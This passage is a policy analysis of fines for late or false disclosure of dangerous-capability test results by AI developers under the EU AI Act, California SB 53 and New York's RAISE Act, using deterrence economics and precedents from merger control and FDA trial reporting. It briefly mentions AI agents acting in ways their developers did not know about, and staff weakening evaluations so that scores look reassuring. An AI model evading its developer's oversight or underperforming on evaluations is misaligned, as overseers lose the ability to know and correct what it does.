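The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a company that took all reasonable care and still missed a deadline should escape a fine. Few companies are likely to succeed with that defence if the Commission judges negligence as the Irish data regulator did in the Twitter case, where staff caused the delay by not following an incident procedure.

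Missing a deadline in the Code of Practice is not on the list of grounds for a fine. To fine the example developer for its 60 days of silence, the Commission would have to show that the broken commitment also breached the Act. It might argue that the developer had not properly assessed and mitigated the risk, because it released a model above its own biological-risk threshold and kept the score from its supervisor. That argument would be much stronger if the developer had added no safeguards before launch.

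A formal request makes the case simpler. Suppose the AI Office had asked on 1 April for all biological test results and given the company until 15 April. From 16 April the company would have been in breach of a duty that Article 101 names expressly. Officials would need to prove the request, the missed deadline and at least negligence, but would not have to argue about what Article 55 implies.

The wording on false information is less clear. It could cover any incorrect information a provider supplies, including a Model Report nobody requested, or only incorrect answers to a request under Article 91. The difference matters in the version of the example where the developer falsely reported on 15 March that no test had crossed the threshold. On the narrower reading, the Commission would have to fine the developer for breaching the Act's substantive duties, or send a formal request and see whether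 the developer repeated the lie.

### How the Commission sets and imposes the fine

The fine may not exceed 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover of up to €500 million. For the example developer, with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million.

Article 101 does not specify which event the "preceding" year comes before. In EU competition law, it is normally the year before the Commission's decision. If the same rule applies here, a fast-growing developer's maximum fine rises while its case is pending. If the example developer's turnover had doubled to €40 billion by the year before the decision, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

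Within the ceiling, the Commission must set a proportionate fine that takes into account the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Duration is the only factor that clearly makes the infringement worse with each further week of silence, and Article 101 does not say how much it should add to the fine. The Commission must also take into account commitments made in codes of practice. That presumably helps signatories who keep their promises, but it is hard to see why it should help a signatory that hid a result from the AI Office.

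Article 101(6) required the Commission to adopt procedural rules, and it has done so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) dates from 20 July 2026. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the power to fine began. A case under the two texts runs as follows:

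1. The Commission may request information, documents or access to the model before it opens any proceedings.
2. It opens proceedings with a view to a fine.
3. It sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. It may ignore anything that arrives later.
4. On request, it gives the provider access to the file. Named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the documents without redactions, under a duty of confidentiality.
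5. It imposes a fine or closes the case.
6. The provider may go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Under the regulation, a provider may ask for more time, with reasons, but must do so before the deadline expires. The company with honest doubts about its test could have asked for an extension if it had received a formal request. Documents sent digitally count as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement, so a company that files late on the last evening risks missing the deadline. Unusable or infected files count as not received, though the sender gets a chance to fix the problem.

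The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, such as withholding information, the period starts on the day the conduct ends. If the example developer's breach ended on 14 May 2027, when it handed over the result, the Commission would have until May 2032. A request for information or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and time spent in court does not count. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

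### Whether the Commission can charge by the day

Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when fixing "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". A periodic penalty payment grows with each day of delay, but nothing in the article empowers the Commission to impose one. The implementing regulation mentions such payments in its rules on time limits but does not create them. Its introduction describes the power under Article 101 as a power to fine.

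The phrase looks like a leftover from other EU laws that provide for daily penalties. The Commission could try to rely on it, but a company would have a strong counterargument, because an authority needs a clear legal basis to impose a penalty and a passing reference is hardly one. As the law is now written, the EU probably has no daily penalty for general-purpose AI models.

The AI Office lacks the daily penalties for late information that are available in EU merger control. Under the Merger Regulation, the Commission can order a company to supply information and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each working day past the deadline. For a company with the example developer's turnover, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or nearly €14 million for a working week. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can raise the final fine for a longer delay, but a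 company deciding whether to wait cannot know by how much.

### Article 99(5)

The AI Act sets a separate, lower fine for faulty information about AI *systems*, the products built on models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, Article 99(5) allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority or a notified body (an organisation that checks products before sale). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 1% is €200 million, a third of the maximum for a model provider with the same turnover.

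Article 99(5) punishes bad answers but, unlike Article 101, does not expressly punish failure to answer. Mondaq describes a similar gap for the AI systems that the AI Office itself supervises. A company may lawfully ignore a "simple" request from the office, but it can be fined if its reply is incorrect or misleading. To make an answer compulsory, the office has to issue the request as a formal decision.

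### California and New York

California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow their own safety framework, and to those that make a prohibited false or misleading statement. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

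An earlier version of SB 53 allowed higher fines, up to $10 million for the most serious repeat violations. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, capped its largest penalties at a share of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, 10% for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model that cost $500 million in computing power, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million.

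New York cut its maximum penalties more sharply, to a tenth of the original amounts. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The amended law allows up to $1 million and $3 million, and the attorney general again brings the action.

Neither state's law defines what counts as one violation. A risk summary that is missing for sixty days could count as one violation, or as sixty if each day counts separately. A false statement that a company repeats in a report, an interview and a letter to customers might count once or three times. In New York, it is also unclear whether the higher penalty for a "subsequent" violation applies to the second breach in a single lawsuit or only after a court has ruled on an earlier breach.

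In California consumer-protection cases, the size of a penalty can depend heavily on how violations are counted. In 2022 a state appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The court counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications as separate violations, at $1,250 each. An attorney general could try the same approach under SB 53. It would fit false public statements better than a late filing, which happens once and has one recipient.

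### The maximum for the example developer

If the example developer also leaves the test result out of the summary that California requires at launch, and publishes it only on 14 May, that is one violation on the simplest count. The maximum fine would be $1 million, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

The company could face larger fines if it conceals the result. It would have omitted the result from its summary, made a false statement about catastrophic risk, and perhaps made another about following its framework. If the framework required it to act on the result, it would also have violated the framework. Together, these would be four violations. The last column below instead assumes that a court counts each of the 60 days as a violation, which neither state law expressly provides for. The New York figures assume that the company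 sells its model there and that the higher penalty applies from the second violation in the same case.

| Law | One violation | Four violations | Each of 60 days counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 | €600 million | €600 million, or more if the cap applies to each infringement | No daily penalty |
| California | $1 million | $4 million | $60 million |
| New York | $1 million | $10 million | $178 million |

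The maximum fine for a single breach in the EU is several hundred times the maximum in California. But a case is easier to bring in California, because SB 53 itself requires the summary at launch and explicitly makes a missing document a violation. The next section discusses whether fines of either size would deter delays.

### Fines for misleading the EU's merger officials

No authority has yet fined a developer under Article 101, so merger control is the best guide to how the Commission might use it. Companies that want to merge must give the Commission accurate information on a short timetable, and they know far more about their own plans than officials do. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect or misleading information.

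In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million over its purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had told officials in 2014 that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it would link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff knew this. It treated Facebook's statements in the notification form and in a later reply to an information request as two separate infringements, and counted the company's cooperation in its favour.

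General Electric's case is closer to that of a developer that reports an evaluation result late. When the company notified the Commission in January 2017 that it was buying LM Wind, a maker of turbine blades, it denied that it was developing a more powerful offshore wind turbine, although it was already offering one to customers. It withdrew the notification and filed again in February with the correct information, so officials had the full facts before they approved the deal. The Commission still fined it €52 million in April 2019. A developer that corrects a false Model Report after two weeks could likewise still be penalized for the original breach.

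When Merck bought the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich in 2015, Sigma-Aldrich failed to disclose a research project to the European Commission. The project was closely tied to a business that the companies had promised to sell to preserve competition, so the omission could have left the buyer of that business with less than it needed. The Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million in May 2021, about six years after the breach.

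These fines were far below their ceilings. Facebook paid a little over 0.4% of its annual turnover and General Electric about 0.05%. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the same shares would be roughly €90 million and €10 million. The Commission could justify a larger fine under Article 101, because its ceiling is higher and withholding information about a biological risk is more serious than withholding it about a turbine. Still, a developer's lawyers would probably tell its board to expect a fine well below €600 million, years later.

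In July 2026, the European Commission formally accused the owner of the shopping platform Temu of failing to comply with several requests for information and documents during an inspection in December 2025, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). The case falls under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies, and the accusation is preliminary. The Commission took nearly eight months to make it, even though officials were on the premises when the alleged failure occurred.

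### Ofcom and 4chan

Merger officials have leverage because the companies they deal with want their approval and do business in Europe. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had neither source of leverage over 4chan, an American message board. In 2025, Ofcom used the UK's Online Safety Act to request 4chan's worldwide revenue and its assessment of the risks from illegal content, but 4chan did not reply.

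In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its information requests, plus £100 for each further day without a response, for up to 60 days. This capped the total at £26,000, although the Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A daily penalty is meant to discourage delay, but £100 a day could influence only a company that was already close to answering.

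4chan had sued Ofcom in an American court before Ofcom fined it, arguing that the regulator had no authority over it. Its lawyer said that it would not pay the fine, and there is no public sign that it has. Ofcom would have to collect through the courts, but 4chan has no known assets in Britain, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties.

Fines are much easier to enforce against a frontier developer than against 4chan. The example developer has European customers and revenue, and national courts can enforce a Commission fine against its assets in the EU. It also needs the AI Office's goodwill for its next model. The 4chan case is a better guide to what would happen with a developer that had no business in the EU but released its model's weights for free download there.

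### Enforcement of the AI laws so far

The Commission took its first formal step, sending requests for information, within a month of gaining the power to fine. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August 2026 that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late for at least some of them, and describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

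The dates of the next steps are less clear. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. She may have been referring partly to the August requests, since the topics Punto Informatico lists (security, outside evaluation and monitoring) are the same. Bloomberg dates the Commission's questions about the summer's hacking incidents to October. But Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that specific questions about the incidents had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

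According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the reports did not give the Commission a full picture and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This lack of knowledge could excuse them, but it could just as easily count against them, because Article 101 covers negligence and a company may be negligent if it fails to monitor its agents.

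OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

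If the proceedings go ahead, they may have little to do with late disclosure. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would breach the Act's safety duties. A charge of late or missing information would need evidence that a company failed to report a serious incident in time or answered a request badly. The unreported RubyGems case might provide such evidence, but nobody has publicly accused either company of giving the AI Office a false answer.

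The companies could also argue that the Hugging Face breach happened before the Commission gained its power to fine, though only shortly before. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission could reply that the duties had applied since August 2025, or base its case on failures that continued into August 2026. It would avoid the problem if it fined a company for a bad answer to a request sent after the power began.

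Campaigners want the Commission to move quickly. Before August, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use its new powers firmly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. But the AI Office has only about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and President Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies with its technology fines. The small staff or Trump's opposition could slow a case or lead to a smaller fine than Article 101 allows.

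The best-known allegation under California's SB 53 came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

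The Midas Project cannot itself sue for a penalty in the dispute, and California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case over it. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states were investigating the AI companies, but ECO does not report under which laws. If the attorney general sued over GPT-5.3-Codex and won, OpenAI would pay at most $1 million for a single breach of the framework.

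## How large a penalty must be to deter delay without discouraging tests

A fine deters a late report only if the fine, multiplied by the chance that an authority will collect it, exceeds the company's profit from the delay. On plausible figures, even the €600 million fine that the AI Act allows against the example developer is too small. But larger fines can also discourage testing, because a company that doesn't run a test has no bad results from it to report.

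### The deterrence condition

The inequality goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other: people do it if they expect more from it than from the alternatives. Suppose a company gains G from a delay and pays a penalty F with probability p. In Becker's model, the expected utility of the delay is

EU = p × U(G − F) + (1 − p) × U(G)

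where U measures how much the company values a sum of money. A risk-neutral company minds a one-in-four chance of losing €600 million exactly as much as a certain loss of €150 million. For such a company utility is just money, and the expression reduces to G − pF. Reporting on time brings neither the gain nor the penalty, so the delay pays only if G − pF is above zero. The penalty therefore deters when

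pF ≥ G

The left side is the expected penalty, the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that the company will have to pay it.

The example developer gave the AI Office its test result 60 days late. Suppose a timely report would have stopped sales of the model for those 60 days, and that sales earn €10 million a day in profit. G is then €600 million, which equals the maximum fine of 3% of the company's €20 billion turnover. The maximum fine would deter the delay only if the company were certain to pay it in full. If p is 0.25, the fine would have to be €2.4 billion, which is 12% of turnover and four times the legal limit.

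If the fine is at its limit and p is 0.25, the expected penalty is €150 million, or fifteen days' profit. Any longer delay is profitable, and the example developer would still gain €450 million on average. At the same p, a fine proportional to the one Facebook paid, about €90 million, would offset little more than two days' profit on average.

These results depend heavily on G, and €600 million is a high figure. The AI Office might have let sales continue if the company added filters. On 15 March, the managers would also have had to guess how the officials would react. If they saw only a 10% chance of a 60-day stop, their expected gain from silence would be €60 million. The table gives the fine that satisfies the condition in each case.

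| What a timely report would have led to | Gain from delay | Fine needed at p = 1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.25 | At p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain 60-day stop to sales | €600 million | €600 million | €1.2 billion | €2.4 billion | €6 billion |
| A 10% chance of a 60-day stop | €60 million | €60 million | €120 million | €240 million | €600 million |
| Filters costing €20 million | €20 million | €20 million | €40 million | €80 million | €200 million |

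The EU maximum is high enough to deter delay for every entry in the lower two rows, but in the top row it is high enough only if payment is certain. The most alarming test results are also the most likely to stop sales, so the maximum is least effective for the results a regulator most wants to see.

A daily penalty would have to meet the same condition for each day. If a day of delay earned the company €10 million and p = 0.25, the penalty would need to be €40 million a day. After a formal order, the company might be nearly certain to pay, so about €10 million a day would be enough. The daily penalties under EU merger control would be about €2.7 million for this company, far below either amount.

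### Raising the probability instead of the fine

Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to make the fine enormous and the probability of having to pay it tiny. A fine mostly moves money from one party to another, so raising it costs society almost nothing, whereas raising the probability means paying for investigators and courts. The statutory caps rule out this policy for AI developers. Once the fine reaches the cap, an authority can strengthen deterrence only by making payment more likely.

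Attitudes to risk could also favour raising the probability of punishment (p) rather than the penalty (F). In Becker's model, a given percentage rise in p deters a risk-lover more than the same percentage rise in F, and the opposite holds for someone who dislikes risk. Becker cited evidence that people who commit serious crimes respond more to the probability. That evidence concerned offences such as burglary and robbery, and it is uncertain whether the board of a technology company would respond the same way, though a founder who has staked everything on winning a race might.

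The probability of a penalty, p, depends on whether the authority notices the breach, decides to pursue it, and wins in court. If it notices half of all breaches, pursues 60% of those and wins 85% of its cases, p is about 0.25. If the authority detected twice as many breaches but brought no more cases, p would not change.

The probability of detection, p, also depends on the company's conduct, because a missing Model Report is easier to spot than a false one. Suppose p is 0.5 for a missing report and 0.05 for a false one. The smallest penalty that deters a false report would then be ten times the smallest that deters a late one. If both carry the same fine, a company that has decided to break the rule is better off filing a false report than filing none.

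Companies also pay fines long after they profit from the violation. Sigma-Aldrich paid about six years after it misled the Commission. At an interest rate of 8%, a €600 million fine due in five years costs a company about €408 million today, so the EU maximum would be too low in the top row of the table even if the fine were certain. Authorities can correct for the late payment by adding interest or deciding cases faster.

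### Reputation, lawsuits and mistakes

Besides the fine, a company could lose customers, pay more for insurance, and face lawsuits from victims. If L is the expected value of these other losses, the condition becomes pF + L ≥ G, so a large L can make up for a small fine. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) warns drug and device companies that they risk litigation as well as enforcement when they fail to publish trial results.

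L is easy to overstate because a bad test result may frighten customers even when the company reports it on time. Only the *additional* loss from being caught hiding the result deters delay. If a developer expected to lose its hospital customers either way, the prospect of losing them would not deter it from delaying.

A manager whose bonus is tied to the launch gains immediately from delaying disclosure, while the shareholders pay the fine years later, perhaps after the manager has left. A penalty large enough to deter the company may therefore not deter the manager who makes the decision.

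Some companies file late without weighing the penalty against the benefit of delay. The developer with honest doubts about its grading was not trying to gain anything from the 60 days. A larger fine might have led it to hire a compliance officer or file the score with a caveat, but would probably not have changed a decision that nobody consciously made. The best evidence on how much lateness is of this kind comes from medicine.

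### Late results on ClinicalTrials.gov

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors of clinical trials more than $10,000 a day for submitting required results late. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials to submit their results to a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last participant's final visit to measure the main outcome. A rule in force since 2017 specifies which trials are covered.

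DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked how well sponsors obeyed the rule. They downloaded the whole registry of more than 316,000 trials and used software to test each entry against the rule's criteria. They excluded trials with official permission to delay and trials whose status was unclear from the public data, which left 4,209 trials with results due by 16 September 2019.

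Sponsors had reported 1,722 of these on time, or 40.9%. Including late reports, they had reported 63.8%, leaving 1,523 trials with no results. The median time to submission was 424 days. This was 59 days past the deadline, almost the same as the example developer's delay. The share of trials reported on time had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines, and they found no sign that the FDA had imposed any.

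They attribute the poor compliance to the lack of enforcement. Their study cannot prove this, since no comparable group of sponsors faced real fines, but it does rule out poor detection as the problem. Anyone with a computer could find the overdue trials, so the chance of noticing a breach was close to one. The chance of a fine was still close to zero, because the FDA did not act on the breaches.

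About two-fifths of sponsors' trials still met the deadline, which Becker's condition cannot explain with p near zero. Those sponsors may have acted out of concern for their reputation, professional habit or a belief that fines might yet come. Differences between sponsors suggest that organisation also mattered a great deal. After adjustment for other characteristics, trials from sponsors with the most registered trials had almost twelve times the odds of on-time reporting of those from sponsors with the fewest. Trials run by companies had three times the odds of those run by universities and other non-industry sponsors outside the US government. The government's own trials had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%.

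Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who advise on FDA matters, say in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026) that in their experience most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibility. Lawyers for the industry have some reason to say so, but the advantage of large sponsors fits their account. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) also lists poor tracking of deadlines and poor coordination with contractors among the common failings. In the 2020 study, however, once a trial was overdue, a company's results were more likely than a non-industry sponsor's to stay missing. That could reflect deliberate withholding by some companies, but it could also reflect small firms going out of business.

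### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has still not fined anyone. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists eight formal notices of noncompliance, the earliest dated April 2021, and the column for penalties is empty. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), a campaign group's account updated in November, also reports no fine to date. DeVito and colleagues had counted 2,487 breaches by September 2019. Even if all eight notices concerned those breaches, fewer than one in 300 would have led to a notice.

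In February 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the FDA for more notices, and for fines where appropriate, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported that the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion. The FDA describes its approach as "risk-based", aimed at the violations that threaten public health most.

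The preliminary warnings do seem to work on the sponsors who get them. CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says* reports that researchers obtained 58 warnings sent between 2013 and April 2021, nearly all about missing results, and found that sponsors then took a median of three weeks to post results. Some of these sponsors may have been about to report anyway, since the FDA chose whom to warn and there was no comparison group. Still, three weeks is quick for overdue results, which suggests that many sponsors could have reported earlier.

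The way the fine works may encourage sponsors to wait. The FDA first sends a preliminary warning, then a formal notice, and a sponsor becomes liable to a fine only if it has not corrected the problem within 30 days of the notice. A sponsor can therefore stay silent until the notice comes, publish within 30 days, and pay nothing for the earlier delay. In the inequality, F is zero for every day before the notice. An AI law that fined developers only for ignoring a reminder would have the same weakness.

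In March 2026 the FDA warned more than 2,200 companies and researchers at once about over 3,000 trials, after an internal analysis found no results for 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the reporting duty (FDA, 2026). Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, expects the messages to bring out hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten, a law professor who worked on the 2023 petition, feared that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". The FDA has not published figures on how many recipients complied.

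It is hard to say whether compliance has improved since 2019. The share of due trials without results was 36% in the 2020 study, and Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) still put it above 30% in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*. The FDA puts it at 29.6%, and an independent tracker cited by TranspariMED puts it at 21.5%. But the FDA did not say which period it had examined, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out. Sponsors of older trials have also had more time to report late, so the share without results can fall even if sponsors do not become more punctual.

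The gap between 29.6% and 21.5% reflects another difficulty. TranspariMED calls the law badly written because FDA staff must dig through each trial's files to establish whether the duty applies. Raising p therefore takes more staff time. Drafters of AI laws could reduce this work by using triggers that officials can check from outside the company, such as a release date, instead of the moment a company "determined" something.

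The AI Office may be readier to pursue a breach than the FDA has been, because a large developer has far fewer models than the drug industry has trials, and each matters more. But a missing result may be harder to detect. Drug-trial sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, as CenterWatch explains, which is how outsiders know that a result is missing. Developers have no duty to register a dangerous-capability evaluation when it begins, so if the example developer deletes its 1 March test from the log, there may be no public trace of it.

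### AI incidents in securities filings

Low disclosure rates are also easy to misread. A 2026 study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* traced 307 AI incidents into companies' securities filings and found that companies had disclosed seven of them, or 2.3%. This figure does not measure breaches of law, so it does not show 98% noncompliance.

To protect investors, securities law generally requires companies to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor. A chatbot that gives one user dangerous medical advice may cause real harm without affecting a trillion-dollar company's share price. To count breaches, researchers would have to establish for each incident that the company had a duty to report it in a filing, that the incident was material, and that the deadline had passed. The figure also does not measure compliance with AI safety laws, whose reports go to other authorities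 and may be confidential. It does suggest that regulators should not rely on securities filings to learn about AI incidents.

### The incentive not to test

The main objection to heavy penalties for late disclosure is that they give developers a reason not to test. A developer that never runs a test has no result to disclose late, so it avoids the penalty.

Shavell (1994) worked out the basic logic in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*. In his model, an owner can pay to learn the true quality of something before selling it. If disclosure is voluntary, the owner can advertise good news and withhold bad news, because buyers cannot tell an owner who is hiding bad news from one who never looked. This makes learning the quality more attractive, and a duty to disclose removes that advantage by preventing the owner from withholding bad news.

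In Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much reason to investigate. A duty to disclose corrects this because the price sellers receive reflects what the information is worth to the buyer. That assumption about price is doubtful for a biological-risk test. The people a pathogen would harm are mostly not customers of the AI model, so its price does not reflect what the test is worth to them. A duty to disclose could then leave developers with too little reason to test.

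Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, applied the argument to safety. Once a company has information about a product's risk, consumers are better off if it must share it. But companies gather more information when they may keep bad results to themselves, and this can outweigh the benefit of requiring disclosure. The tradeoff disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, and so gains nothing by hiding the risk. Even then, a company might not bear the full cost of catastrophic harm, since damages could exceed everything it owns.

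A hypothetical example shows how fines affect a company's decision to test. Suppose a test costs €5 million and has a 20% chance of a bad result. A good result wins contracts worth €30 million. Disclosing a bad result costs the company €600 million in lost sales, so it will hide the result if the expected penalty for doing so is lower. Without a disclosure duty, the test is worth 0.8 × €30 million − €5 million = €19 million. A disclosure duty reduces that value by 20% of what a bad result costs the company, whether in lost sales or expected penalties.

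| Penalty for hiding a bad result | Cost of a bad result to the company | Value of running the test | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €19 million | Tests, hides bad results |
| €90 million at p = 0.25 | €22.5 million | €14.5 million | Tests, hides bad results |
| €600 million at p = 0.25 | €150 million | −€11 million | Does not test |
| €600 million at p = 1 | €600 million | −€101 million | Does not test |

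The company stops testing once a bad result would cost it more than €95 million. None of the four penalties leads it to report a bad result to the AI Office. It tests and conceals a bad result if the fine is small, and doesn't test at all if the fine is large. Concealment may be less harmful than not testing, because the company can still add safeguards quietly and an employee can still disclose the result.

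The example exaggerates somewhat, because it ignores the value to the developer of fixing a dangerous model before someone misuses it and assumes a high chance of a bad result. If that chance were 2%, the test would be worth running even if the company had to disclose every bad result, for about €12 million. The objection is strongest when a developer already suspects a bad result, which is also when the test is most useful.

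Evidence from clinical trial reporting cannot show how much disclosure penalties discourage testing in practice. A drug maker must run trials to win approval, so it cannot avoid the reporting duty by not testing.

### Adding a duty to test

The natural remedy is to require the test as well as the disclosure. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires state-of-the-art evaluations. California relies more on the testing that a developer promises in its own framework, which is weaker if the developer writes the promise narrowly.

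On the figures above, a company that thought it would have to disclose every bad result would skip the test unless the expected penalty for skipping it was at least €101 million, which is more manageable than €2.4 billion. A missing evaluation is also easier to detect than a hidden score, because it leaves a gap in the Model Report. If p were 0.5 for a missing test, a fine of €202 million would be enough, about a third of the EU maximum.

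The duty to test cannot replace the penalty for hiding results. If p for concealment stays at 0.25, the company will run the required test, see the bad score, and conceal it. The test can also be done badly. Staff who dread a high score can give the model too little time, choose easy questions, or put little effort into elicitation, and the low score will look reassuring. The "state of the art" requirement sets some minimum, but judging whether a company met it takes expertise that a small office may lack.

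Disclosure rules can also discourage tests beyond the required minimum. If an engineer tries a new and harder evaluation, the company may have to disclose the result, whereas a competitor that runs only the required tests has no such result to disclose. One remedy would be to have outside testers choose and run the evaluations. Another would be to have developers register each required evaluation before it starts, as sponsors register clinical trials. Registration would make missing results visible and so raise p, but it would do little for the engineer, whose managers might then refuse to register the experiment at all.

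### Leniency for companies that come forward

Leniency means a lower penalty, or none, for a party that promptly reports its own breach. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed that an authority can use leniency to save money without weakening deterrence, by giving those who confess a guaranteed penalty slightly below the expected penalty for those who don't.

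If a company has a 25% chance of being fined €600 million, its expected penalty is €150 million. Suppose the AI Office charged €149 million to any company that confessed before an investigation began. A company already in breach would save €1 million on average by confessing and, if it dislikes risk, would also value the certainty. A company still deciding whether to break the rule would face almost the same expected penalty as before, so deterrence would hardly change. The AI Office would receive the information and save the cost of an investigation.

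If the AI Office forgave the fine entirely, a company could profit from the delay, then confess and keep the profit. But a reduced fine of €200 million would be too high, because the company would expect to pay less by staying silent. The right figure depends on p, the probability of being caught. An authority that almost never catches anyone must set the reduced fine very low if it wants confessions. At p = 0.01, the fine would have to be below €6 million.

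Kaplow and Shavell considered harmful acts that are over by the time the party reports them, but a company that delays disclosure may still be gaining from the delay. On day 10, the example developer still has €500 million of profit to make. If it confesses and sales stop, it loses that profit and also pays €149 million, while the expected penalty for staying silent is €150 million, so it will stay silent. Once the contracts are signed and the gain is secure, the same offer becomes attractive. Leniency would therefore be better at getting companies to reveal old secrets than at shortening a profitable delay. It would work best with a company that missed a deadline by mistake and has little to lose by saying so.

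The US Environmental Protection Agency has run a programme of this kind since 1995, and revised it in 2000. Under its audit policy, a company that finds its own violation can avoid the "gravity" part of the penalty, which reflects how serious the breach was. To avoid all of that part, the company must meet nine conditions, including finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, disclosing it within 21 days of discovery, and generally correcting it within 60 days. It must also come forward before the government or someone else would have found the problem. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75% reduction in that part.

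The agency can still charge for the economic benefit of the violation, which corresponds to G in the deterrence condition. A company that saved $2 million by installing a filter late may have to give up that amount, which would keep it from profiting by breaking the law and then confessing. The policy also excludes repeat offenders, violations that caused serious actual harm, and violations found through monitoring that the law already requires.

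Suppose a similar policy applied to the developer with honest doubts. On 20 March an internal audit finds that the company should have filed the score with its Model Report, and the company sends it to the AI Office on 10 April, the last of the 21 days. The office would waive the part of the fine that reflects gravity. It could still recover 26 days of profit, or €260 million, if a timely report would have stopped sales, but the company would owe little or nothing if the report would have changed nothing. The waiver would cover only the late filing, so the AI Office could still act on the risk itself.

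The American policy would need one change before it could be adopted here. Because Article 55 requires evaluations, someone could argue that anything connected with them came from legally required monitoring and so did not qualify. The drafters would have to distinguish between finding a dangerous score, which the company had to look for, and discovering that nobody had reported it.

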